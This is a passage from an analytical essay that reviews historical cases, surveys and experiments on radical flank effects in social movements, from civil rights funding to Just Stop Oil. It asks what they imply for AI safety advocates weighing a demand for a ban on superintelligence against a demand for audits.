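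The popular version would then be easy to test. Half the respondents would read about the campaign for a ban before judging the candidates, and the researchers would check whether this shrank the penalty for backing audits. A larger penalty would indicate assimilation. A second round some weeks later would show whether the change lasted. It would also help to ask politicians how much they expect each position to hurt them politically, since they act on their own estimates, which may be wrong.

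None of this would rule out other causes in the real world. After Sean McElwee's campaign to abolish ICE, nearly every Democratic candidate for president endorsed some reform of the agency. The Center for New Liberalism's essay attributes this apparent window shift to the news that the government was separating migrant children from their families at the border. Similarly, when AI agents hack companies, support for audits may rise among people who have never heard of a proposed ban. To separate the effect of such an event from that of an extreme demand, a researcher would need surveys from before and after the event, and ideally a similar issue where shocking news came without an extreme demand. She would also need to count the extreme demands that had no apparent effect, which lists of examples rarely include.

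### Deadlock

The same essay also argues that extreme proposals paralyse legislatures. It claims that proposals such as closed borders or Medicare for All make even moderate reform of immigration or health care less likely, and that Congress is passing less legislation than ever before. On this view, extreme demands change public debate without changing the law.

The essay does not explain what causes the paralysis. One possibility is that supporters of the extreme proposal reject the moderate bill as a sell-out, which would cost it votes on its own side. Another is that legislators find it more rewarding to campaign against the extreme proposal than to negotiate over the moderate one. A survey experiment would not detect either effect, because its respondents are not defending seats or negotiating a bill.

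A decline in the number of laws is weak evidence, though, because Congress also passes little when the parties share power and refuse to cooperate, whatever activists are asking for. The deadlock may also cause the extreme proposals, since people who have watched several modest bills die have less reason to ask for modest bills. A fair test would compare issues within the same Congress, some with a prominent extreme demand and some without, and see which group had more moderate bills pass.

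Defenders of large demands can cite the essay's own example, the public health insurance option, which was a radical idea two decades ago and now looks moderate next to Medicare for All. Critics can reply that Congress still has not passed a public option.

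## Did radicals help or hurt moderates in past movements?

Real movements involve things that survey experiments leave out, such as donors, elections and opponents who fight back. But researchers can't observe the same movement without its radicals, so they compare years, places or campaigns that also differ in other ways. Groups with radical demands have also often used radical tactics, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

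### Donations to the civil rights movement

The American sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study radical flank effects systematically, in the civil rights movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he classifies a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate its "objectives, rhetoric, and tactics" seem to outsiders. This definition puts agenda and tactics on a single scale, so his results are hard to apply to people who make extreme demands politely.

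Haines's 1988 book tests the common belief that Black radicals harmed the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. He tracked how much money seven organisations received from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations and government from 1952 to 1970. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists them in Haines's order from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines took rising donations to the moderates as a sign of a positive radical flank effect, and falling donations as a sign of a negative one.

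Outside income for the civil rights movement's moderates began to rise in 1957. In the early 1960s, around the time of the Freedom Rides, donations to the whole movement grew to between five and seven times their initial level, and the moderates received the larger share of the new money, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*. (Its author runs Social Change Lab, a research group that commissioned polling on Just Stop Oil's protests.) After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE fell. Del Toro's *On SNCC's 60th Anniversary* dates the loss of liberal money to June 1966, when SNCC replaced its slogan "Freedom Now" with "Black Power".

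These figures count against the simplest backlash theory. If white donors had turned against the whole movement, the moderates should have lost money along with SNCC and CORE. Total giving also grew dramatically over the decade, so the moderates did not just collect what the radicals lost.

It is harder to show that the radicals caused the growth. The moderates' income started rising three years before the student sit-ins of 1960, from which SNCC emerged, so something else must have started it. Later in the decade, changes inside the foundations mattered too. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 per cent of the Ford Foundation's domestic spending in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. New leaders had taken over at Ford, and its programme staff were pushing for more support for racial justice. According to Greater Diversity News' *Funding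 a Social Movement*, one Ford programme officer had visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC and taken a grim view of funding them, partly because he doubted their abilities. A foundation that wanted well-run grantees would have preferred the Urban League to SNCC whether or not SNCC alarmed it. Riots may still have helped persuade Ford's leaders to spend more on race, so this explanation and Haines's can both be partly right.

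Morgan mainly criticizes the data. Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 per cent of the income figures. He also had none for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he argues that their growing appeal made the moderates more acceptable.

For much of the period, the flank was radical mainly in its tactics. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) credits SNCC with leading local sit-ins and voter registration drives, and CORE with pioneering the Freedom Rides, on which activists rode interstate buses through the South to challenge segregation. The NAACP also wanted to end segregation, but put more faith in the courts. SNCC adopted the more radical agenda of "Black Power" during several summers of urban riots, so donation totals cannot show whether a donor who switched to the NAACP in 1967 disliked SNCC's new slogan or was frightened by riots that SNCC had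 not started.

Haines also argues that radicals helped to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two large social programmes, because Congress faced a racial crisis and preferred the old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League to anything more radical. But all four became law before the Watts riot of August 1965 and before "Black Power". In 1966, The Harvard Crimson reported that Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former Labor Department official, had told CBS News that the summer's riots had led to a "withdrawal of sentiment" by whites and to the defeat of President Johnson's civil rights bill that year. The most disputed part of that bill, a ban on housing discrimination, became law in April 1968, a week after King's murder and during more riots. Congress may have acted faster out of fear of the riots, grief for King, or both.

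Donations are also an imperfect measure of whether moderates are succeeding, because moderates who receive money from donors who fear the radicals may have to change their own goals to keep it. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) describes an earlier period, when the NAACP moved its focus from racial violence to education under the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund.

### Resistance campaigns around the world

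Political scientists have looked for radical flank effects in much larger samples, though only for violent tactics. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. In 48 of them, an armed group was active at the same time, either as part of the movement or separately. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims.

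| Armed group active at the same time | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| Inside the movement | 29 | 41% |
| Outside the movement | 19 | 53% |

The gap of 14 percentage points in success rates between campaigns with and without an armed group could easily be due to chance (p = .136). Armed groups inside the movement were associated with a larger gap, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once Chenoweth and Schock controlled for factors such as democracy, population and the strength of the state. They conclude that nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks, "but seldom because of them". They warn that their sample is too small for much confidence.

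They did find a possible indirect harm. After adjusting for population, they estimated that campaigns with a violent flank drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one. Larger campaigns were more likely to win. People may stay home when protest becomes more dangerous.

Chenoweth and Schock held goals constant by including only campaigns with maximal aims, because they thought earlier researchers had confused violence with radical goals and uncompromising rhetoric. Their result is therefore about tactics alone and cannot show whether a movement that wants a treaty banning superintelligence helps one that wants audits.

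Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of the same database but found that radical flanks had a positive effect on campaigns' progress, according to Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) in *The Radical Flank*. The two results are compatible, because a campaign can win concessions and still fail to bring down the government. Chenoweth and Schock suspected something similar from their case studies, where violent flanks helped only in the short term, if at all.

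How moderates are organised may also affect whether radicals help them. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, studied 307 campaign-years (each a single year of a single campaign) between 1946 and 2006. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 per cent of the years in which groups with the same broad goals carried out at least three terrorist attacks, and in 36 per cent of the other years. Terrorism was associated with a much higher chance of gains for campaigns with a central leadership and clear lines of authority, but with no detectable difference for the rest.

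Their explanation is that governments make concessions to moderates to isolate violent groups, which is worthwhile only if the moderates can control their own supporters. In Thailand in 2006, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections after a protest campaign against him and said that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to infiltrate the campaign and cause violence. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers replaced the moderate Tamil parties, which were too weak to keep their followers.

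The result is less solid than it sounds because it depends on the years with both terrorism and a centralised campaign, which are fewer than the 93 years with terrorism or the 94 with a centralised campaign. The effect also disappeared when Belgioioso and colleagues used riots, or a general indicator of violent flanks, instead of terrorism.

Applying these findings to AI policy would be a mistake. The database that Belgioioso and colleagues used includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, and PauseAI's record London protest had 300. Most of those campaigns also faced dictatorships, unlike AI safety advocates in Washington and London.

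An older study by the sociologist William Gamson comes closer to their situation. It uses a random sample of 53 groups that challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Chenoweth and Schock report that, in his data, less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant groups were pursuing the same interests. "Militant" may refer to agenda as well as tactics here, but because the sample was random, Gamson did not choose cases because something interesting had happened in them.

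### Violence and voters

The damage from violent tactics has been most visible at elections. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that nonviolent protests led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights, while violent ones moved the discussion towards crime and control. Counties near nonviolent protests voted more Democratic in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of the riots that followed King's murder in April 1968, Wasow compared places where it rained that month with places where it didn't, since rain keeps people off the streets. He estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans that autumn, and probably decided the election for Richard Nixon.

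Haines and Wasow studied overlapping years and drew opposite conclusions, largely because Haines counted donations and Wasow counted votes. The Urban League could have had a record year for fundraising while the voters it needed elected a president who ran on law and order. In Wasow's findings, the damage came from riots and other violence, so they are not evidence against all radical tactics. The sit-ins were nonviolent, but they broke the law and many whites considered them outrageous. More than 60 per cent of Americans disapproved of King in 1966, according to Waging Nonviolence.

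Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) studied how a 2016 riot in Barcelona affected support for the 15-M movement, which opposed austerity. The riot broke out when police evicted squatters from a former bank, during a survey that asked about the movement. Support was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. Core supporters hardly changed their minds, and most of the fall came from people with weaker ties to the movement. This is assimilation, since people held a broad and mostly peaceful movement responsible for a fight in one neighbourhood.

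The same thing may have happened to the US Green Party. Dasch and colleagues report that Farrer and Klein (2022) found the party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. But saboteurs choose their targets, and a county with logging or a new ski resort may differ politically from its neighbours.

Some evidence on violence is more positive. Dasch and colleagues also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests by Shuman and colleagues, whose model predicted that conservatives would support the protesters' main policy goals more when nearby protests mixed violent and nonviolent action. But radical tactics can hurt moderates even without violence. According to Waging Nonviolence, disruption by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain led to a British law with tougher penalties for nonviolent protesters, and the law applies to moderates too.

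### Groups with bigger demands

Radical agendas have a better record than violence, but the evidence on them is thinner and consists mostly of single cases. Historians of American labour, for instance, found that employers and politicians began to negotiate over collective bargaining and the eight-hour day only after radical socialist unions had organised in the early twentieth century. This fits a positive radical flank effect, but industry was also changing fast in those years, and the socialists went on strike as well as making demands.

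The sociologist Jo Freeman (1975) saw a similar pattern in the women's movement. According to Chenoweth and Schock, she found that lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals went further than most, strengthened the bargaining position of the National Organization for Women, the main reform group. Belgioioso and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that "violent activities" helped. That description does not fit the groups Freeman wrote about, and it shows how easily researchers can mistake a finding about demands for one about violence.

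McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied the campaign for the Texas Equal Legal Rights Amendment, a change to the state constitution that voters approved in 1972. Open disagreement among women in the movement allowed the moderates to distance themselves publicly from the radicals and so appeal to the political establishment. This benefit depended on outsiders noticing the difference between the two groups.

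Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, compared the US civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements. Moderates gained by distancing themselves from radicals after activism had peaked or the authorities had made concessions, provided that the state was not repressing the movement. Moderates did not benefit from radicals before or during the peak when repression was heavy.

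The campaign for same-sex marriage is a weaker example. The communication scholar Cloud argues that GetEQUAL, a militant group with a broader idea of equality, gave the mainstream Human Rights Campaign the push it needed to win in 2015. Her evidence is a study of GetEQUAL's actions and website. But the victory came from the Supreme Court, after years of litigation and a large rise in public support. Her argument therefore needs evidence that GetEQUAL affected the judges or the public, which its website cannot provide.

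The anti-abortion movement offers the most direct comparison between radical agendas and radical tactics, because it has had both. Rohlinger (2005) found that moderate groups could benefit when more rigid groups used extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves to avoid harm when those groups turned to violence. If this holds elsewhere, a group that calls for a ban on superintelligence in a policy paper poses a much smaller risk to people campaigning for AI audits than one that attacks a data centre.

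### Fossil fuel divestment

The campaign for fossil fuel divestment is the closest historical parallel to the AI dispute. From 2012, the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org urged universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. They argued that most of the companies' known reserves had to stay in the ground, which would mean shutting down most of a large, legal and profitable industry. The campaign's tactics were far less radical than its agenda. Students mainly wrote petitions and lobbied trustees, though some occupied university buildings.

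Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) studied whether Bill McKibben's fossil fuel divestment campaign changed what the American press discussed about climate change. They used software to analyse about 42,000 news articles on the subject from 2011 to 2015, tracking which ideas appeared and how they were connected. Divestment itself made limited headway, but as it entered the debate, milder policies that the press had largely neglected, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. Schifeling and Hoffman interpret this as a radical flank effect on public discussion, and conclude that McKibben's influence went beyond the number of universities that sold their shares.

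This real-world result is roughly what the popular version of the Overton window predicts. It also suggests that making an extreme demand can do more to advance milder proposals than to win the demand itself. An AI safety advocate could reasonably hope that a campaign to ban superintelligence would get reporters to write about licensing.

But this press attention has not led to a federal carbon tax in the United States. When Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, it relied on subsidies instead. The carbon tax also had support from economists, including some conservative ones, so it may have gained attention without McKibben's help. Journalists had other reasons to write about carbon prices between 2011 and 2015, when President Obama introduced limits on power station emissions and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference. Schifeling and Hoffman could not observe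 the same period in the United States without a divestment campaign.

### "Defund the police"

The demand to "defund the police" is the best-known recent case in which a radical agenda seems to have hurt moderates. It spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Some activists who used the slogan wanted to abolish police forces, while others wanted to move part of police budgets to social services.

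In Gallup's polling in summer 2020, 47 per cent of Americans supported the milder idea of moving some police money to social programmes, and 15 per cent supported abolishing the police. Between June 2020 and September 2021, the share who told the Pew Research Center that their area should spend less on policing fell from 25 to 15 per cent, while the share who wanted more spending rose from 31 to 47 per cent.

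Police budgets followed the polls. In August 2020 the city council in Austin, Texas, voted to cut or redirect about a third of its police budget. Within a year the state legislature passed a law penalising large cities that cut police spending, and Austin restored the money. In Minneapolis, most of the city council had promised to dismantle the police department, but in November 2021 voters rejected a proposal to replace it, by 56 per cent to 44.

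The slogan also came up in negotiations over a moderate bill. The House had passed the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which would have banned chokeholds in federal policing and made some federal grants depend on local reforms. Talks in the Senate collapsed in September 2021. Tim Scott, the Republican negotiator, said he would not help reduce police funding after major cities had defunded their police. Putting conditions on grants is much less radical than abolishing a police force, but Scott put them in the same category, as assimilation would predict.

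The case is ambiguous. Murders rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, which would probably have turned voters towards more policing whatever slogan the activists had used. Negotiators also disagreed over other parts of the bill, especially whether people should be able to sue individual officers. Many states restricted chokeholds after the protests, so moderates did not lose everywhere.

By Haines's measure, donations, the 2020 protests might even count as a success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy* reports that billions of dollars of new money began to flow to organisations working for racial equity, though it also warns that rich donors may be uncomfortable with radical change. But the main federal bill failed, so donations are weak evidence of progress on legislation.

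Divestment may have helped a carbon tax while "defund" hurt police reform partly because defunding was easier to confuse with the moderate policy. A university selling shares and a government taxing carbon are separate actions by separate institutions, so a politician could support the tax without appearing to endorse divestment. Grant conditions and defunding both involve taking money from the police, so opponents could easily present grant conditions as a mild form of defunding. Two cases cannot establish this explanation, but if it is right, audits and disclosure rules should be easier than licensing to keep separate from a ban on superintelligence, because a licensing authority could enforce a ban by refusing every application.

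### Which came first?

All these comparisons are vulnerable to reverse causation, because moderates' chances of success also affect whether radicals appear. A winning movement attracts ambitious newcomers, and activists who have won one demand start thinking about the next. Radicals would then be common in successful movements even if they hadn't caused the success. Haines's data are open to this reading, since the moderates were already raising more money before SNCC existed.

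Failure can also produce radicals. Chenoweth and Schock concede that low turnout may have led some activists to take up arms, rather than armed activists reducing turnout. Belgioioso and colleagues add that factions may turn to terrorism when a campaign stays small or drags on without results. Radicals would then look harmful because they tend to appear in campaigns that are already losing, which may explain some of the 14-point gap in Chenoweth and Schock's table. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

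As with the campaign to abolish ICE, an outside event may have caused both the radical demand and the moderate reform. George Floyd's murder led to calls to defund the police and to bans on chokeholds within the same few weeks. States would probably have passed many of the bans even if nobody had called for defunding.

Checking the order of events only partly solves the problem. Belgioioso and colleagues made sure that, within each year, the terrorist attacks came before any concessions. For their case studies, Chenoweth and Schock chose campaigns where the armed group had formed either before the peaceful one or when turnout was highest, so that low turnout could not explain the violence. But activists may attack because they see a government weakening, and the attack will then come before a concession that the government would have made anyway.

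Chance events provide better evidence. In Wasow's study, rain affected who rioted, and in Barcelona, a riot happened to interrupt a survey. Both methods need a sudden event in a particular place. The idea of divestment spread over several years, and people could read about it anywhere. A demand for a ban on superintelligence spreads in the same way. As a result, researchers have much firmer evidence that riots reduce support for a movement than they have for any effect of radical demands.

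## What do experiments and surveys on radical flanks show?

Experiments can separate the effects of radical demands from those of radical tactics, which historical cases rarely allow. Researchers write the description of the radical group, so they can pair violent methods with modest aims, or peaceful methods with radical aims, and randomly assign participants to read different versions. Most experiments have varied only the tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) also varied the agenda, which makes it the most useful study for the dispute over AI safety demands.

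### Tactics and agenda, varied separately

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the first about animal rights (1,116 people) and the second about climate change (1,656 people). Every participant read about two groups campaigning on the same issue. The description of the first group varied, but everyone read the same description of the second, which was moderate.

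In the animal rights experiment, each participant read one of four descriptions of the first group, chosen at random. Each description paired a moderate or radical agenda with moderate or radical tactics. Under the moderate agenda, the group wanted better conditions on factory farms and asked Americans to eat less meat. Under the radical agenda, it wanted people to stop eating animals and using animal products altogether. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins. The radical tactics were blocking traffic, keeping people out of meat companies' offices, drenching streets and delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. This two-by-two design lets researchers measure the effects of a radical agenda and radical tactics separately.

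Participants rated the first group and then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, which holds demonstrations with singing and speeches to make the public aware of how farm animals live. They rated how radical its tactics and agenda seemed, how much they identified with it, how much they thought other people supported its agenda, and how much they supported it themselves.

The climate experiment followed the same plan. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. Simpson and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the climate data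 and added a question about whether participants would attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains were about 0.14 standard deviations (0.24 ÷ 1.70 and 3.84 ÷ 27.8), where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. This is a small effect that would move a participant from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Willingness to act for the moderate climate group rose by a similar amount.

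A radical agenda had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either the animal rights experiment (P = 0.72) or the climate experiment (P = 0.71). In the animal rights experiment, participants identified more with the moderates after reading about a group with a radical agenda (P = 0.011), and they gave different answers about how much other people supported the moderates (P = 0.002). Neither effect appeared in the climate experiment.

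The agenda result is the relevant one for groups like MIRI, which make maximal demands politely. According to the popular version of the Overton window, such demands should make advocates of audits seem more acceptable. Simpson and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this effect and no evidence of the opposite.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda did reduce support for the group that held it. Support was 4.46 when the group's agenda was moderate and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. Radical tactics reduced support by only about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99. If AI follows the same pattern, which neither side in the AI dispute expects, an organisation that asks for a ban on superintelligence will lose a lot of public support, and organisations that ask for audits will be about as popular as before.

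### How far the agenda result can be trusted

The experiments may have found that the agenda had no effect on the moderates because they tested it less strongly than the tactics. In the climate experiment, participants rated the two agendas 26 points apart on a 100-point radicalness scale, compared with 46 points for the two sets of tactics. Even the "moderate" agenda, a 15-year phase-out, scored 40. A wider gap between the agendas might have produced an effect on the moderates, although the gap in the animal rights experiment was wide enough to reduce the first group's own support by almost two points.

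The P-values of about 0.7 also come from comparisons that pool peaceful groups with violent ones. The averages for each of the four versions show peaceful groups with a radical agenda separately, and that case is the closest to the AI dispute.

| First group's agenda and tactics | Support for the animal rights moderates (7-point scale) | Support for the climate moderates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
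| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group was peaceful, a radical agenda went with slightly higher support for the moderates in both experiments, by about 0.13 standard deviations for animal rights and 0.06 for climate. A rough calculation, assuming that equal numbers of people read each version, puts the pooled gain at 0.09 standard deviations. There would be about a one in ten chance of seeing a gap that large if the agenda made no difference. This evidence is too weak to show that peaceful radicals help moderates, but the experiments don't rule out a small benefit, so citing them as proof that maximal demands do nothing for moderates goes too far.

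When the first group was violent, a radical agenda was associated with slightly lower support for the moderates, but the difference between the peaceful and violent cases was not statistically significant in either experiment (P = 0.064 and 0.366). The finding may matter for Stop AI, although its blockades are meant to be non-violent.

The moderate groups in these experiments also had hardly any agenda to compare. One raised awareness of cruelty to animals, and the other mainly taught people about climate science and lobbied governments in general terms. Participants rated both agendas low for radicalness, about 2 out of 7 and about 21 out of 100, so neither had much room to look milder. A law that forces AI developers to hire outside auditors would impose costs on particular companies, and it might have more room to look milder. In the survey experiments that tested policies without any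 groups attached, people ranked specific policies against each other, and an extreme proposal did make a milder one look more centrist. Both findings can be true if people judge policies by comparing them with the alternatives and judge groups mainly by how they behave.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders may treat tactics as a more reliable guide to a movement than its agenda, because tactics are things that have actually happened, while a group words its agenda carefully to present itself well. If so, the public would learn little about how extreme AI safety advocates are from a footnoted treaty proposal.

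### Why the moderates gained

Simpson and colleagues argue that radical tactics help moderates by making them look less radical in comparison. In the climate experiment, participants who read about a group that threw stones rated the moderates' tactics at 14.9 for radicalness, compared with 19.1 among those who didn't. Those who read about the stone-throwing group also identified more with the moderates, and people who identified more with the moderates supported them more.

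The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because Simpson and colleagues varied the first group's tactics but only measured how radical the moderates seemed and how much participants identified with them. Participants might identify with a group because they already support it, and the statistics would look much the same. The climate experiment also showed signs of assimilation. Once the researchers accounted for how much support participants thought the moderates had among other people, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. Contrast and assimilation may both have occurred, with contrast slightly stronger.

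Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, people might remember that animal rights activists had thrown blood at trucks but forget which group did it. The experiments also didn't include anyone trying to confuse the two groups. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are the same people, and to grow if the moderates publicly disown the radicals.

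Everyone who rated the moderates had also just read about another organisation, either peaceful or violent. The experiments therefore show that the moderates fared better alongside a violent group than alongside a second peaceful one, but not whether they fared better than they would have alone.

Party allegiance did not affect the results, which is mildly encouraging for a movement that needs votes from both American parties. Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular, but they did not change participants' answers to questions about eating less meat or about climate policy. An AI safety organisation could likewise become more popular without increasing support for its bill.

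### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Social Change Lab surveyed the British public before and after a real campaign. In the week of 7 November 2022, Just Stop Oil protesters climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, to stop traffic and press the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again in the week or so after the protests. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. Markus Ostarek and colleagues carried out the research and published a journal version in 2024.

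Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, an increase that Social Change Lab says is equivalent to 1.75 million people. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, the more their support for Friends of the Earth (P = 0.007) and identification with it (P = 0.004) tended to grow.

Because the same people were surveyed twice, stable traits such as age or general politics cannot explain changes in their answers. But there was no control group of people in a Britain without the protests, so the effect of the protests cannot be separated from that of other events in the same fortnight. The COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November, and support for climate policies rose over the same period. Social Change Lab attributes that rise mainly to the summit.

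Linking each person's change in support to their change in awareness partly addresses the problem, because the summit reached everyone but people differed in how much more they heard about Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab also points out that growing awareness was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, so it doubts that general interest in the climate explains the link. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who followed climate news closely that week would have read more about both the protests and the environmental charities commenting on the summit, and might have come to like the charities for reasons unrelated to the protests.

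A reader of the report also suspected that some people claim to know about environmental groups to seem well informed. The survey supports this suspicion, since about 60 per cent of respondents said they had heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up. Comparing each person's answers across the two surveys reduces this problem, because someone who bluffs in the first will probably bluff in the second. The comparison does not address another problem, which Social Change Lab concedes. By naming and briefly describing both organisations, the survey may have created some of the contrast it was measuring.

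Even at face value, the effect is tiny. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in the survey's own units, the protests account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point total rise in support. Most of the 1.75 million would then have come from other causes, such as the summit. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition, give money or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, but this could easily be chance (P = 0.19). Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, judge that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

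Berglund and colleagues also surveyed 250 people in July 2023 and found that 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Many of the others thought it wanted to stop all use of fossil fuels immediately. Only about 14 per cent of the newspaper articles that named the group mentioned oil and gas licences. The M25 study therefore concerns radical tactics, because the public had barely noticed the group's demand, which was narrower than its name suggests.

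Over Just Stop Oil's three years of protests, worry about climate change in Britain hardly changed. Support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell during the summer of 2023, but Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protests caused the drop, since so few people connected the two. They think Conservative voters were responding to the government, which argued that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. A Conservative minister, Grant Shapps, also called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". None of the laboratory experiments included a politician who linked a moderate group to a radical one.

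### Attempts to repeat the result

Dasch and colleagues ran two experiments at about the same time as Simpson and colleagues, without knowing the Simpson team's results. Their experiments varied only tactics. In each, participants read a fictional newspaper article about a larger, peaceful protest group and a smaller one. The experiments tested whether the larger group did better when the smaller one was violent.

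The British experiment involved 485 people and a dispute over a university that was serving less green food at its events. The larger of two protest groups demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. In the violent version, the smaller group harassed people who would not sign its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the larger group was 3.36 out of 7 when the smaller group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The gain was half a standard deviation, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found.

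In the American experiment, 455 people read about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County. Comparison with a violent group raised support for the peaceful group by only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Support for the violent group was 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful, although participants read the same description of it.

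Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history may explain the difference. The American article said the groups had once been a single movement that split over tactics, while the British article did not mention a shared past. Sample size is a simpler explanation. The American estimate of 0.16 is very close to the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found, but an experiment needs about 800 people in each condition to detect an effect that small reliably, and Dasch and colleagues had about 150. If sample size explains the difference, the effect is real but the American study was too small to detect it reliably, and the British estimate is probably too large.

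The British result also fits badly with contrast, which should make the peaceful group look milder when the other group is violent. Participants instead rated it as slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08 out of 7). In the American experiment, the other group's violence made no difference to how extreme the peaceful group seemed. The moderates in Britain gained support because people identified with them more. Perhaps people want to side with the decent half of a movement, whether or not its methods seem milder to them than before.

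Kane (2025), a student at Stanford, repeated the British experiment in December 2025. *Replication of The Radical Flank* reports a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in support for the moderates (P = 0.86). The 127 participants were American, and fewer of them were conservative than in the original. Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, as the original had reported. With so few people, the result is consistent with a true effect anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.4. This is evidence against the large British estimate but almost no evidence for or against an effect of 0.14.

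A much larger French experiment is harder to dismiss. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered survey of 8,001 people, representative of the French population. Participants read about one of four climate protests (a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure) or were in a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests. The researchers found no evidence that extreme protests raised support for a more moderate climate group.

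If the French researchers divided their participants evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. So the effect that Simpson and colleagues found either does not occur in France or depends on details of their experiment. For example, their participants always read about two groups, and the moderates benefited when the other group was violent rather than peaceful, whereas the French researchers compared extreme protests with a control condition. National attitudes to protest may also matter. No journal seems to have published the French study yet, but its size and preregistration make it the strongest single piece of evidence against a positive radical flank effect from tactics. It does not test the effect of radical agendas, because the French researchers varied only what the protesters did.

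### The activist's dilemma

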